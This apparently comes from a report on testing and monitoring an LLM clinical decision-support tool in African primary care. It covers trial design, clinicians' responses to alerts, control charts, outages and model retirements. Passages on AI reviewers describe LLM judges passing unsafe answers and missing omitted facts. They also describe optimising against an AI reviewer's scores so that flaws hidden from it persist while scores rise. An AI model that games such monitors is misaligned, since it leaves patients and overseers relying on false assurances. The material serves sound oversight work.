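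Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Someone with untreated high blood pressure will usually feel fine after two weeks but may have a stroke ten years later. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same buildings, so those without the tool may have learned from colleagues who had it, which would make the difference between the groups smaller.

Another possible explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The software let officers copy the tool's suggestions into the record, and the researchers found little change in specific actions. Among patients with a high fever, 76% in the tool group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose or treat high blood pressure, or to send malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons involve only a few hundred patients,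 so they could have missed a modest change. Agweyu and colleagues still see strong evidence that care improved, but ratings of notes can't provide evidence that strong. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* reports a better test, in which physicians examined the Nigerian patients themselves.

### How large a trial has to be

The trial aimed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a great deal to expect of advice on a screen. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

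*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The constants give 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The table doubles the result to cover two groups, multiplies it by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, and allows for losing 10% of patients, as the trial's planners did.

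| Change to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 35,900 |
| Hospital admission or death falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | 182,300 |
| Treatment failure falls from 6% to 4.5% | 11,500 |

The planners calculated 9,000 for the first row. The effect in the second row is close to the trial's estimate, so a trial nearly four times as large might have settled whether the tool reduces treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues' figure of more than 100,000 patients applies to rare events, mainly admissions and deaths, which are the outcomes that matter most. In the trial, these events affected 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the charity that sponsored the trial, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed. That is fewer than in the table's third row, probably because rare events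 cluster less. Without the 1.5 multiplier, that row would be 121,500. The team decided not to extend the trial.

A programme that reached 1,000 clinics, each seeing 50 patients a day, could find 139,000 patients in three days. Following them up would take more work. Two calls to each patient would mean 278,000 calls, which at five minutes each is a year's work for about 12 people. Instead of calling patients, a large programme could start its clinics in random order and count admissions and deaths from hospital records. It would need more patients than the table suggests, because everyone at a clinic would be in the same group. It would also need records that link a clinic visit to a later admission, which many countries don't have.

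It is also hard to show in a small trial that a tool is safe. An independent board reviewed the Kenyan trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending it. The whole trial had 33 serious events, so about three would be expected in the first 1,000 patients. With so few events, the board could have detected a very large increase in risk, but not a doubling. Reviewers later judged that the tool had caused none of the 33 events.

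### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 replies that had produced red alerts in the trial. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate, including 1.1% in the worst category. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions to be unjustified.

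Only 42 of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 674 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved advice that the panel had not faulted. In most of these cases, the officer must have done less than the alert recommended, because only 195 officers' decisions followed the advice in full. On this evidence, officers' usual mistake was not following good advice. The 2024 review had raised the opposite concern, about officers adopting harmful advice. The two reviews covered different versions of the tool and different kinds of output, so the problem may have changed, or both problems may persist.

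The officers may have had reasons that the notes don't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for the recommended test. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who credited the tool with catching an infant's heart defect, told NPR that she finds its recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. A host could ask staff to choose a reason whenever they dismiss a red alert, with "patient can't afford it" and "not in stock" among the options, and use the answers to decide which alerts to change and which supplies to buy.

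Reviewing red alerts also won't reveal dangerous visits where the tool showed a green tick. An officer who has learned to trust the tick may stop looking for problems the tool missed. Reviewers at the supervised sites should therefore also read the records of some green-tick visits, starting with patients who later came back or went to hospital.

### From Nairobi to a rural clinic

The trial took place in Penda's clinics, which have had electronic records since 2017 and have laboratories and pharmacies on site. Managers can see each alert and what the officer did next. The trial excluded emergencies and people whom researchers couldn't contact afterwards, and only 1.5% of the patients were over 55.

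A rural public clinic may have one nurse and a paper register. To use a tool like this, she would have to start typing notes for every patient, so her manager can't use the trial's finding that visits took about the same time with and without the tool to predict how long hers would take. She may have no laboratory to run the blood tests it recommends. She may also have less training than a clinical officer and be less likely to recognise bad advice. CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in Indian public health care, where the tools have to fit into the routines of workers who are already stretched.

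The benefit could also be larger than at Penda. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that regular audits and feedback had left less room for the tool to improve care at Penda, and that clinics with fewer resources might gain more. If they are right, a trial in such clinics would be easier as well as more relevant. Where 6% of patients have a treatment failure, 11,500 patients would be enough to detect a one-quarter reduction in failures, about a third of the number needed at Penda's failure rate (last row of the sample-size table).

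### Trials in poorer countries

Few researchers have run trials of medical AI where local oversight and maintenance capacity are thin. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) found 86 randomised trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. The United States had 27 and China had 26, while Bangladesh, Malawi, Rwanda and Viet Nam had one each.

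The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) cites 86 trials, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries. The figure of four is correct only if China is excluded, although the World Bank classed China as upper-middle-income in those years. The count without China is still more useful to a ministry in Malawi, because 21 of China's 26 trials were in gastroenterology, and most of those involved hospital specialists looking for growths with a camera.

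Newer reviews suggest only slow change. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers 54 trials published from 2017 to 2025 and names only two countries that aren't rich, China and Egypt. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* includes a trial of 1,195 women in Nigeria, in which a stethoscope with AI roughly doubled the odds of detecting pregnancy-related heart weakness.

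Of the 86 trials, 70 reported a favourable main result, and Han and colleagues suspect that researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Half the trials had 359 patients or fewer. The AI Consult trial is therefore unusual in being large and in publishing an inconclusive result.

The main attempt to fill the gap is Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), which the Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome launched in February 2026 with $60 million. The money will support evaluations over three years, according to Wellcome's *EVAH*. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab and the African Population and Health Research Center ran the competition for grants, and the funders made the final selection.

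EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered up to $1 million for 3- to 12-month studies of tools in early use, and up to $3 million for 12- to 24-month studies of the effect on health and health services. These two types of study match the supervised sites and the controlled comparison fairly well. At least 80% of each grant must go to organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, so the programme should also increase the number of people there who know how to check a tool. However, the largest grant would provide only about $22 per patient for 139,000 patients, which has to cover consent, follow-up and the review of suspected failures.

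EVAH's *Research Projects* lists the studies it has chosen. In Malawi, researchers will randomise groups of health workers or clinics to compare an existing digital system for treating childhood pneumonia with a version that adds AI. Other randomised studies will take place in two Indian states and in Ethiopia, where clinics will switch between using the tool and working without it. In Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Nigeria, another project will study LLM advice in pharmacies, which many people visit instead of a clinic. Several of these settings resemble the rural nurse's much more than Penda's does.

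EVAH's first call for proposals excluded tools that patients use directly, and EVAH plans no further calls at present. But Horizon1000 and the Nigerian maternal platform will probably advise patients directly. Such chatbots need controlled comparisons at least as much as AI Consult did, since no health worker checks their answers. The donors could fund these comparisons from the grants that pay for the chatbots, drawing lots to decide which districts get the service first.

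## Monitoring the tool with few staff

A controlled comparison lasts months, but clinics may use the tool for years. Over that time its accuracy can drift as the patients, the equipment, people's working habits or the tool itself change. The example district has one data officer to watch for drift and can perhaps borrow a clinician for two days a month. That is enough for basic monitoring if the clinician does only the work that needs clinical judgement.

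### Five signals, cheapest first

| Signal | How the district measures it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool on, and do staff use it? | Requests to the tool per clinic per day, compared with visits | Whether anyone reads the advice |
| Have its inputs changed? | Patients' ages, length and language of notes, share of visits without a temperature or pulse | Changes in the tool itself or in treatment guidelines |
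| How often does it raise alerts? | Share of visits with a red alert | Dangerous visits with no alert |
| How often do staff override it? | Share of red alerts that staff leave unresolved | Whether the staff or the tool was right |
| Was the advice right? | A clinician reads a random sample of visits | Rare harm, and anything the notes leave out |

The data officer can probably compile the first four from the tool's logs in about a day a month, if the agreement gives the district access to the logs.

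The district should count use separately for each clinic, because an average can hide a clinic where staff have stopped using the tool. Agweyu and colleagues report that in September 2024, clinical officers used AI Consult in 81% of visits at Penda's Kangemi clinic and 41% at Umoja 2. Logs can also show use by staff who should not have access. During the later randomised trial, a wrong setting briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool.

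Small changes in the inputs can matter. The 2024 version of AI Consult interpreted "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. New nurses from another training college could bring many new abbreviations, and nobody would think of their arrival as a change to the tool.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changed inputs and for worse performance. Inputs can change without the advice getting worse, for example when a school health day brings in younger patients, and a vendor's update can make the advice worse for the same patients. To catch a bad update, the data officer can run 50 of the stored test cases through the tool every month, for about $2, and list those where the alert colour or the recommended medicine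 has changed. A few changes are normal because LLM replies vary slightly from run to run, and a clinician needs to read only the listed cases.

An alert rate is hard to interpret by itself. In Penda's 2025 study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who couldn't. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* suggests that the officers had learned to avoid common mistakes. That is likely, but they may also have learned what to type to avoid a red alert. The alerts are informative, since physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and 34% of those that ended green. But 34% is still a lot, so a clinic with few alerts isn't necessarily safe.

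In the same study, unresolved red alerts in the group with the tool fell from 35–40% of visits to 20% after Penda began coaching. But the officers who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end, and the group's average hid this. The data officer should therefore look at individual figures too. A very low override rate could mean that the alerts are good or that staff accept whatever appears on the screen.

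### A hundred visits a month

Each month the data officer lists the visits in which the tool gave advice, has a spreadsheet pick 100 at random, and sends the notes and replies, without names, to a clinician who doesn't work at the clinics. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 17 hours. The clinician fills in a short form:

- From the nurse's notes alone, what would you have done?
- Could the tool's advice harm this patient (no, minor harm, major harm)?
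- Does the advice leave out anything important?
- Could the clinic have carried it out?
- Did the nurse follow it?

The clinician answers the first question before opening the tool's reply, because reviewers can also be swayed by it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding an AI system's verdict from human auditors for the same reason. The question about omissions matters because a reply can be correct in every sentence and still omit the most dangerous possibility. In the 2024 review of AI Consult, nearly a third of the harmful replies missed an important possible diagnosis.

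Some notes will have too little detail to judge, and the clinician should count these separately rather than replace them with fuller ones. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) excluded 21 of 90 LLM answers because they were cut off or impossible to judge, and two AI reviewers had called a disproportionate number of those answers unsafe.

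The site check and the budget allowed for reviewing far more cases, one per clinic per day, and a district that can fill the posts needed for this should do so. A district that can't should review at least a hundred cases a month, which costs about $6,500 a year at the Rwandan price for a doctor's answer.

Reviewers differ in strictness. In Penda's 2025 study, pairs of physicians agreed on whether a note contained an error only somewhat more often than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the 2024 review, one panel member gave 10 of the 37 most serious ratings. If the district changes its reviewer, the harm rate may therefore jump even though the tool is the same.

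Agweyu and colleagues prepared their panel with a half-day workshop, then had everyone score the same 30 records and compared the results with answers that four physicians had agreed on. The district can keep a set like this and give it to each new reviewer. Even in Nairobi, only 46 of Penda's 162 applicants met the basic requirements, and finding reviewers may be harder outside a capital city.

### The control chart

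The number of harmful replies will vary from month to month by chance, because the 100 visits are different each time. A control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, helps to separate this ordinary variation from a real change. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) argues that statistical methods can act as a guardrail for medical AI and need much less data than AI-based monitoring does. The district plots each month's share of harmful replies and draws a line at the upper limit:

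*upper limit* = *p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of harmful replies at the start and *n* is the number of reviews each month. The square root gives the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a month's result typically falls from *p* when nothing has changed. Three standard deviations is the usual distance because chance alone rarely produces a result that far from *p*.

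Suppose 8% of the reviewed advice is harmful at the start, about the rate in the 2024 review. With 100 reviews a month, the standard deviation is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100), or 2.7%. The upper limit is three standard deviations above 8%, or 16.1%, so it takes 17 harmful replies in a month to cross it. The table shows how the chart performs if the harm rate doubles to 16%.

| Reviews a month | Clinician's hours | Upper limit | Harmful replies that cross it | Average wait to detect a doubling | False alarms |
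|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 19.5% | 10 | 3.7 months | One in 15 years |
| 100 | 17 | 16.1% | 17 | 2.3 months | One in 35 years |
| 200 | 33 | 13.8% | 28 | 1.2 months | One in 30 years |
| 100, with the line at two standard deviations | 17 | 13.4% | 14 | 1.3 months | One in 3 years |

In the example district, a doubling would add about 3,300 harmful replies a month, or 7,700 in the 2.3 months before the alarm. A false alarm every 35 years is more caution than the district needs, and the last row shows that it can have a much earlier warning for the price of one false alarm every three years or so. A written rule can use both lines:

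- **Up to 13 harmful replies:** Nobody needs to act on the chart.
- **14 to 16:** The clinician reviews another 100 visits within two weeks. If the two samples contain 28 or more harmful replies between them, the district treats it as an alarm.
- **17 or more:** On the same day, the person with authority to stop the tool reads the harmful cases and looks for something they share, such as one medicine or one clinic. That person switches off the part of the tool responsible, or the whole tool if there is no pattern, and tells the vendor. It comes back on when a new sample of 100 has fewer than 14.
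- **A death or serious injury that a reviewer traces to the advice:** The district responds as if 17 replies had been harmful, whatever the chart shows, and makes any report that the law requires.

After its first three months of reviews, the district should replace the 8% with its own starting rate, because its tool, patients and reviewer will be different. With 300 reviews, that rate is accurate to within about three percentage points.

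The chart can miss smaller changes for years. A rise from 8% to 10% would add 10,000 harmful replies a year in the district, but with 100 reviews a month, the results would take about four years on average to cross the upper limit. Combining a year's reviews makes such a rise easier to detect. With 1,200 reviews, a limit set two standard deviations above 8% would be 9.6%, and if the true rate were 10%, the year's result would exceed that limit about 70% of the time. A cumulative-sum chart also combines results, updating a running total each month of how far they have exceeded the expected rate.

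Even if the reviewer finds no major harm in 300 reviews, the true rate could still be about 1% (three divided by the number of reviews), or 5,000 visits a year.

### Making a few reviewers go further

The district could choose four of its 40 clinics as sentinel clinics and watch them more closely than the rest, as disease surveillance programmes often do. A reviewer who visits a clinic can re-examine patients, compare the notes with the paper register and find out what happened to patients the nurse referred.

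As in the controlled comparison, though, 25 visits from one clinic give less information than 25 from different clinics. The usual correction divides the number of reviews by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of reviews per clinic and *r* is the correlation between visits at the same clinic. If *r* is 0.02, 100 reviews from four clinics give about as much information as 68 reviews of visits drawn at random. Staff who expect a reviewer may also take more care than usual. Sentinel clinics are therefore better for finding out why harm happens than for estimating how often it happens, and the 100 monthly reviews should still come from all 40 clinics.

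Pooling results across districts helps more. If ten districts use the same version of the tool and each reviews 100 visits a month, their combined upper limit is 10.6%, and they would detect a rise in harmful replies from 8% to 10% in under four months instead of four years. Each month, they need to share only how many visits they reviewed and how many replies were harmful, so patient records can stay in their districts. Countries could pool their results the same way. Each district should still keep its own chart, since a fault that affects only one language could be hidden in the combined total. Reviewers would also have to score the same practice cases first, because otherwise differences between districts would mostly reflect how strictly their doctors score.

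The clinician can also spend a few extra hours reviewing visits where harm is more likely, such as those where the patient came back or went to hospital, or where the note is very short. In the 2024 review, the panel found a safety problem in 14% of the officers' high-quality notes and 63% of the totally inadequate ones, before the tool had given any advice. The chart should exclude these targeted cases because they would make the tool look more harmful than it is.

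### An AI system as first reader

A second LLM could review 2,000 visits a month for perhaps $80, but the evidence that it could do this well is mixed. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared an LLM with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant at two US Mayo Clinic sites and found 93.1% agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but results varied widely by task, scoring instructions and model. Better instructions can help a lot. In *Artificial Authority*, an LLM reviewer's average error on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.20 to 0.62 after developers gave it examples and guidelines.

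High agreement can be misleading when harm is uncommon. If 8% of replies are harmful, an AI reviewer that approves every reply agrees with the clinician 92% of the time. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of decision support for children in which AI reviewers, asked for a pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of LLMs came within one point of clinicians on 79% to 93% of ratings. Agreement was lowest on clinical safety, although the LLMs tended to be stricter than the clinicians there.

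It is hard to predict whether an LLM that checks a tool's answers will be too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLMs and two independent clinicians judged 50 medical answers, and the LLMs approved 14 to 32 percentage points more of them than the stricter clinician did. The two clinicians agreed only moderately, so part of that gap reflects one person's strictness. In *Judge-dependent safety gains*, one LLM was too strict. It called 46 answers unsafe that another LLM called safe, and two clinicians agreed with the second LLM on all 46. Human reviewers can also be unreliable. The same study excluded a third physician who had labelled 88% of one set of answers unsafe but only 6% of another, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 ratings.

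The clearest weakness of AI readers is that they miss omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that LLMs in eight set-ups could barely tell an intact clinical note from the same note with one fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), when LLMs agreed with clinicians that an answer was incomplete, they rarely named the same missing item. Checking each fact in a recording's transcript against the note partly worked as a remedy, but a rural clinic has no transcript. LLMs also grade Kinyarwanda answers poorly.

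Adding more AI readers helps less than it might appear because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested LLMs on choosing the better of two answers, using non-medical data. The errors of ten LLMs had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent reviewers by the formula for sentinel clinics. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict and were equivalent to only 1.4 reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among the leading models, so a reader from a rival company is a sensible precaution but gives limited protection.

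An AI reader can help a clinician find more harmful advice without reading more visits. Suppose 160 of 2,000 visits contain harmful advice, and the AI flags half of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, for a total of 172. If the clinician reads 50 flagged visits and 50 random unflagged ones, they will find about 25 with harmful advice for the district to learn from, compared with about 8 in 100 random visits.

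The district's estimate of the overall harm rate is no more precise than before, because half the harm occurs in the 1,828 unflagged visits and the clinician has read only 50 of them. If the clinician read only flagged visits, the district would estimate the harm rate at 4%, half the true rate.

The AI reader's model and instructions must also stay fixed, because changing them will shift the results on the chart. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of software that writes clinical notes, in which changing only the AI reviewer's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%.

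### The health worker as the last check

AI Consult leaves every decision to the clinical officer, and other decision support tools are also presented as safe because a human decides. This protects patients only if that person can recognise bad advice and has time to do so.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions were invented and were wrong far more often than a good tool's would be, so the figures don't transfer directly to a clinic. But a tool that is rarely wrong might make its users check even less.

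In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians trained to use AI were still misled by its errors. Their diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower when the LLM's advice contained errors than when it didn't. A seminar notice from KAUST, a Saudi university, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), describes the comparison group as having no AI, but according to the trial's abstract, that group received AI advice without errors. The 14-point difference therefore measures the effect of wrong advice and doesn't show that physicians would do better without the tool.

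*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both effects among 46 physicians assessing skin conditions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision far more likely, while wrong advice made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

According to the same review, non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong advice more often, people defer more when advice is hard to check, and explanations from the AI don't reliably help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more training protected against over-reliance, but the study included only 20 radiology residents.

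Community health workers have much less training than any of these people. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Indian community health workers, who knew little about AI, often treated its output as infallible. Wadhwa et al. (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, gave such workers chatbots that differed only in how they presented advice. The workers preferred advice told as a story to plain information, but relied on it uncritically when the case was ambiguous, so a chatbot that workers like better may be less safe.

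Other evidence suggests that clinicians rely on AI too little. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no sign that physicians who received a chatbot's assessment had copied it into their notes. According to Agweyu and colleagues, Penda's officers followed only 22% of the helpful recommendations in the 2024 review, but 58% of the harmful ones.

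The gap between those two figures may be smaller than it looks. The researchers reviewed the cases with major safety concerns and found that in most of them the tool had endorsed or failed to correct a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer "follows" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. The tool still failed to catch these mistakes, but it hadn't led officers to make them.

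Too many alerts make matters worse. When Penda tested AI Consult, red alerts for missing details of the patient's history appeared so often that Penda had to relax the rule. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. If 40% of visits start with a red alert, a clinic with 50 patients a day gets 20 of them. Judging by the trial, roughly one of the 20 will be unsafe or inappropriate. The nurse has to reject that one and act on the other 19 in visits of about 11 minutes each, while the outside reviewer has almost as long just to read the advice.

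The tool helps most where the nurse knows least, which is also where she is least able to catch its mistakes. The district can take several steps to rely less on her catching them. The tool can ask for her plan before it shows its advice. A fixed rule in the software can check dose arithmetic, which needs no LLM and no judgement. The district can set the tool to advise phoning a doctor instead of recommending the few medicines most dangerous in the wrong patient. The district can also cut red alerts to a number staff have time to read, though this will mean missing some real problems.

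### Monitoring by the vendor

A vendor can see the logs from all its customers and has engineers who understand them, so it could spot a bad update sooner than any district. But it loses business if it finds harm. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for monitoring after release. Agweyu and colleagues doubt that developers and health services will accept the extra work unless regulators require it.

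An organisation that checks its own tool may use a method too weak to find much harm. During the 2025 study, Penda relied on staff to report safety concerns and found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. But staff can report only the harm they notice and suspect the tool of causing.

If a vendor uses an AI reviewer's scores to choose between versions of its product, it will tend to keep versions whose mistakes the reviewer can't see, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out. The scores may then rise while the advice gets worse. They cite an instruction given to LLMs that cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI reviewer and by 13.1 according to another. The instruction also cut the share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. One author co-founded a company that builds systems for holding clinical AI accountable,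 so he may gain from stricter checks, but the argument doesn't depend on his word.

The vendor can reasonably supply the figures from the logs and warn every customer when one of them finds a fault. The district should draw the random sample, choose the clinician who reads it and keep the chart. A vendor that sees the sample in advance could tune its product to those cases, and a reviewer paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient.

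Someone else therefore has to pay the reviewer. Research grants are a poor fit, since EVAH, for example, doesn't fund broad deployment of tools. The tool's donor could pay the $6,500 a year into the district's own budget for as long as the clinics use the tool.

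## Keeping the service running through outages, updates and lost funding

Clinics also have to cope when the tool gives no advice. Power and connections fail, vendors replace their models, and donors and suppliers leave. These disruptions do more damage if staff have forgotten how to work without the tool.

### Power and connection

According to Vinci and colleagues, about 910 million people in low- and lower-middle-income countries depend on health facilities with no electricity (433 million) or an unreliable supply (478 million). SEforALL's *World Health Day 2026* (2026) estimates that 100,000 facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack adequate power. Vinci and colleagues also collected sensor readings from clinics that have a supply.

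| | Nigeria | DR Congo | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities measured | 93 | 25 | 210 |
| Outages per day | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Median length of an outage | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Share of readings with voltage within 10% of normal | 27% | 74% | 87% |

Most of these outages are short enough for a tablet's battery to cover, but the router also needs a small battery to keep the clinic connected. In the Congolese facilities, a quarter of outages lasted 81 minutes or more, so a clinic there can expect one that long about every six days. In the Nigerian facilities, the voltage was outside the normal range almost three-quarters of the time, which can ruin chargers and routers, so a voltage stabiliser might help them more than a generator.

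Solar panels with batteries can cover longer outages. Vinci and colleagues report that systems recently installed in African primary care clinics cost $10,000 to $19,000 each, plus $400 to $500 a year for upkeep. New batteries, needed every five to seven years, can cost up to 35% of the original price. Buying a $15,000 system for each of the example district's 40 clinics would cost $600,000. The district would then need about $18,000 a year for upkeep and should save another $35,000 a year for batteries. The AI tool's budget shouldn't have to cover all of this, since the vaccine refrigerator and the lights use the same power. But donors often pay for the panels and leave the upkeep to the ministry or the clinic, and Vinci and colleagues say that such systems stop working within a few years.

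Measurements of clinics' internet connections seem to be rarer, so a host has to rely on its own site check.

### Local or hosted

A tool that runs on a computer in the clinic keeps working when the internet fails. The vendor can't change it overnight, and patients' notes stay in the building. But the district's one engineer then has 40 computers to look after, probably running several versions of the software, and a dangerous fault stays in each clinic until somebody installs the fix.

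Image-reading software is usually better run locally. It is small enough to run beside the X-ray machine, and large images take a long time to upload, as the Thai eye clinics found.

Choosing between a hosted and a local model is harder for LLMs. At $0.04 a visit, a hosted model costs each clinic in the district about $500 a year. A computer that can run a useful model might cost $3,000 and last four years, or $750 a year before repairs. If it draws 300 watts for eight hours a day, it uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours, while a whole primary care clinic may need less than 20 a day. A model that fits on it is also likely to be less accurate than the vendor's best. Small models did poorly on African medical exam questions in 2024, though newer ones have probably narrowed the gap.

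| | Computer in the clinic | Server run by the ministry | Vendor's computers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the internet fails | Keeps working | Stops | Stops |
| Who can update it | The district's engineer | The ministry | The vendor |
| Time to correct a dangerous fault | Weeks, if someone must visit | Hours, if staff are on duty | Hours |
| If a foreign government blocks access | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops |
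| Main weakness | Accuracy, and 40 machines to maintain | Needs skilled staff in the capital | Depends on one company |

A ministry server suits a country with the staff to run it, because it keeps control within the country without putting a computer in every clinic. Few districts could run one themselves. A district whose clinics pass the network check can reasonably use a hosted LLM if it prepares for losing access to the model. In a clinic that fails the check, a hosted tool will be slow and frustrate staff, and a paper guideline may serve them better than a weak local model.

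### Why a new version is a new device

A hospital that buys a replacement X-ray machine checks it before using it on patients. A software update often keeps the same name and looks the same on the screen, so staff may not realise that it needs checking too. The tuberculosis software described earlier shows how much an update can change.

Fehr and colleagues ran three versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. The versions were about equally good at telling ill people from healthy ones, but they spread their scores differently across the 0–100 scale.

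| Version | People sent for testing at a threshold of 40 | Cases missed at that threshold | Threshold needed to find about as many cases as a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20 of 99 | 40 |
| 6 | 45.9% | 11 of 99 | 47 |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33 of 99 | 20 |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 but kept its threshold at 40 would have missed three times as many cases. The laboratory's workload would have fallen by more than three-quarters, and managers might well have welcomed this as a sign that the new version was better.

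An update can also cause the opposite problem by increasing the number of laboratory tests. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the Korean product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. At the old threshold, the new version found 17 more cases but required 570 more laboratory tests, an increase of 36%. After the researchers raised the threshold from 0.217 to 0.480, the two versions found the same number of cases with almost the same number of tests.

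Newer versions are often better, but an update that improves results in one country can worsen them in another. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) found that version 7 of CAD4TB was clearly more accurate than version 6 in Bangladesh. With each version set to find 90% of cases, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared rose from 61% to 73%. Updating qXR from version 2 to version 3 brought a smaller gain, and the threshold for finding 90% of cases barely moved, from 61 to 60. In the South African results, however, version 7 of CAD4TB at its matching threshold would have sent about 970 more people for testing than version 6 did, and found three fewer cases. A programme like that one would have done better to refuse the update.

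Fehr and colleagues report that makers treat the changes between versions as trade secrets. A programme therefore can't tell from the vendor's notice whether an update changed the scores or only the menus, so it has to test each update.

### What became of the model tested in Kenya

The officers in the AI Consult trial used GPT-4o. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers of applications such as AI Consult (OpenAI, 2026). On 14 October OpenAI announced that developers would lose access on 14 January 2027. The trial's results came out in the summer of 2026, according to the New York radio station WNYC, so a ministry that bought the same model after reading them would have had about half a year to use it.

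OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. Its published policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, and GPT-5 did get six. OpenAI emails customers who are using a model, but for a clinic, that customer is usually the company that built the nurse's application. That company may not pass the message on, so the district's data officer should check OpenAI's public list of retirements every month.

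OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It is probably a better model, and switching is technically easy. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* explains that Penda gave a general model written instructions, instead of training a specialized one, so that it could switch models later. But Penda also adjusted those instructions until its officers could tolerate the number of alerts GPT-4o gave. Another model may apply the same instructions more strictly or more loosely, much as a score of 40 means something different in a new version of CAD4TB.

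Response speed can change too. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it replied quickly. A more accurate model could be worse for the clinic if it takes 40 seconds to reply.

### A short retest

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before switching. The district can use its 300 stored test cases for this. The data officer runs them all through both versions and lists the cases where the alert colour, the medicine or the referral differs. Two clinicians read the two replies in each listed case without knowing which version produced which, and mark any that could harm the patient. They also read 20 pairs that appear to match, in case one of the replies leaves out something important.

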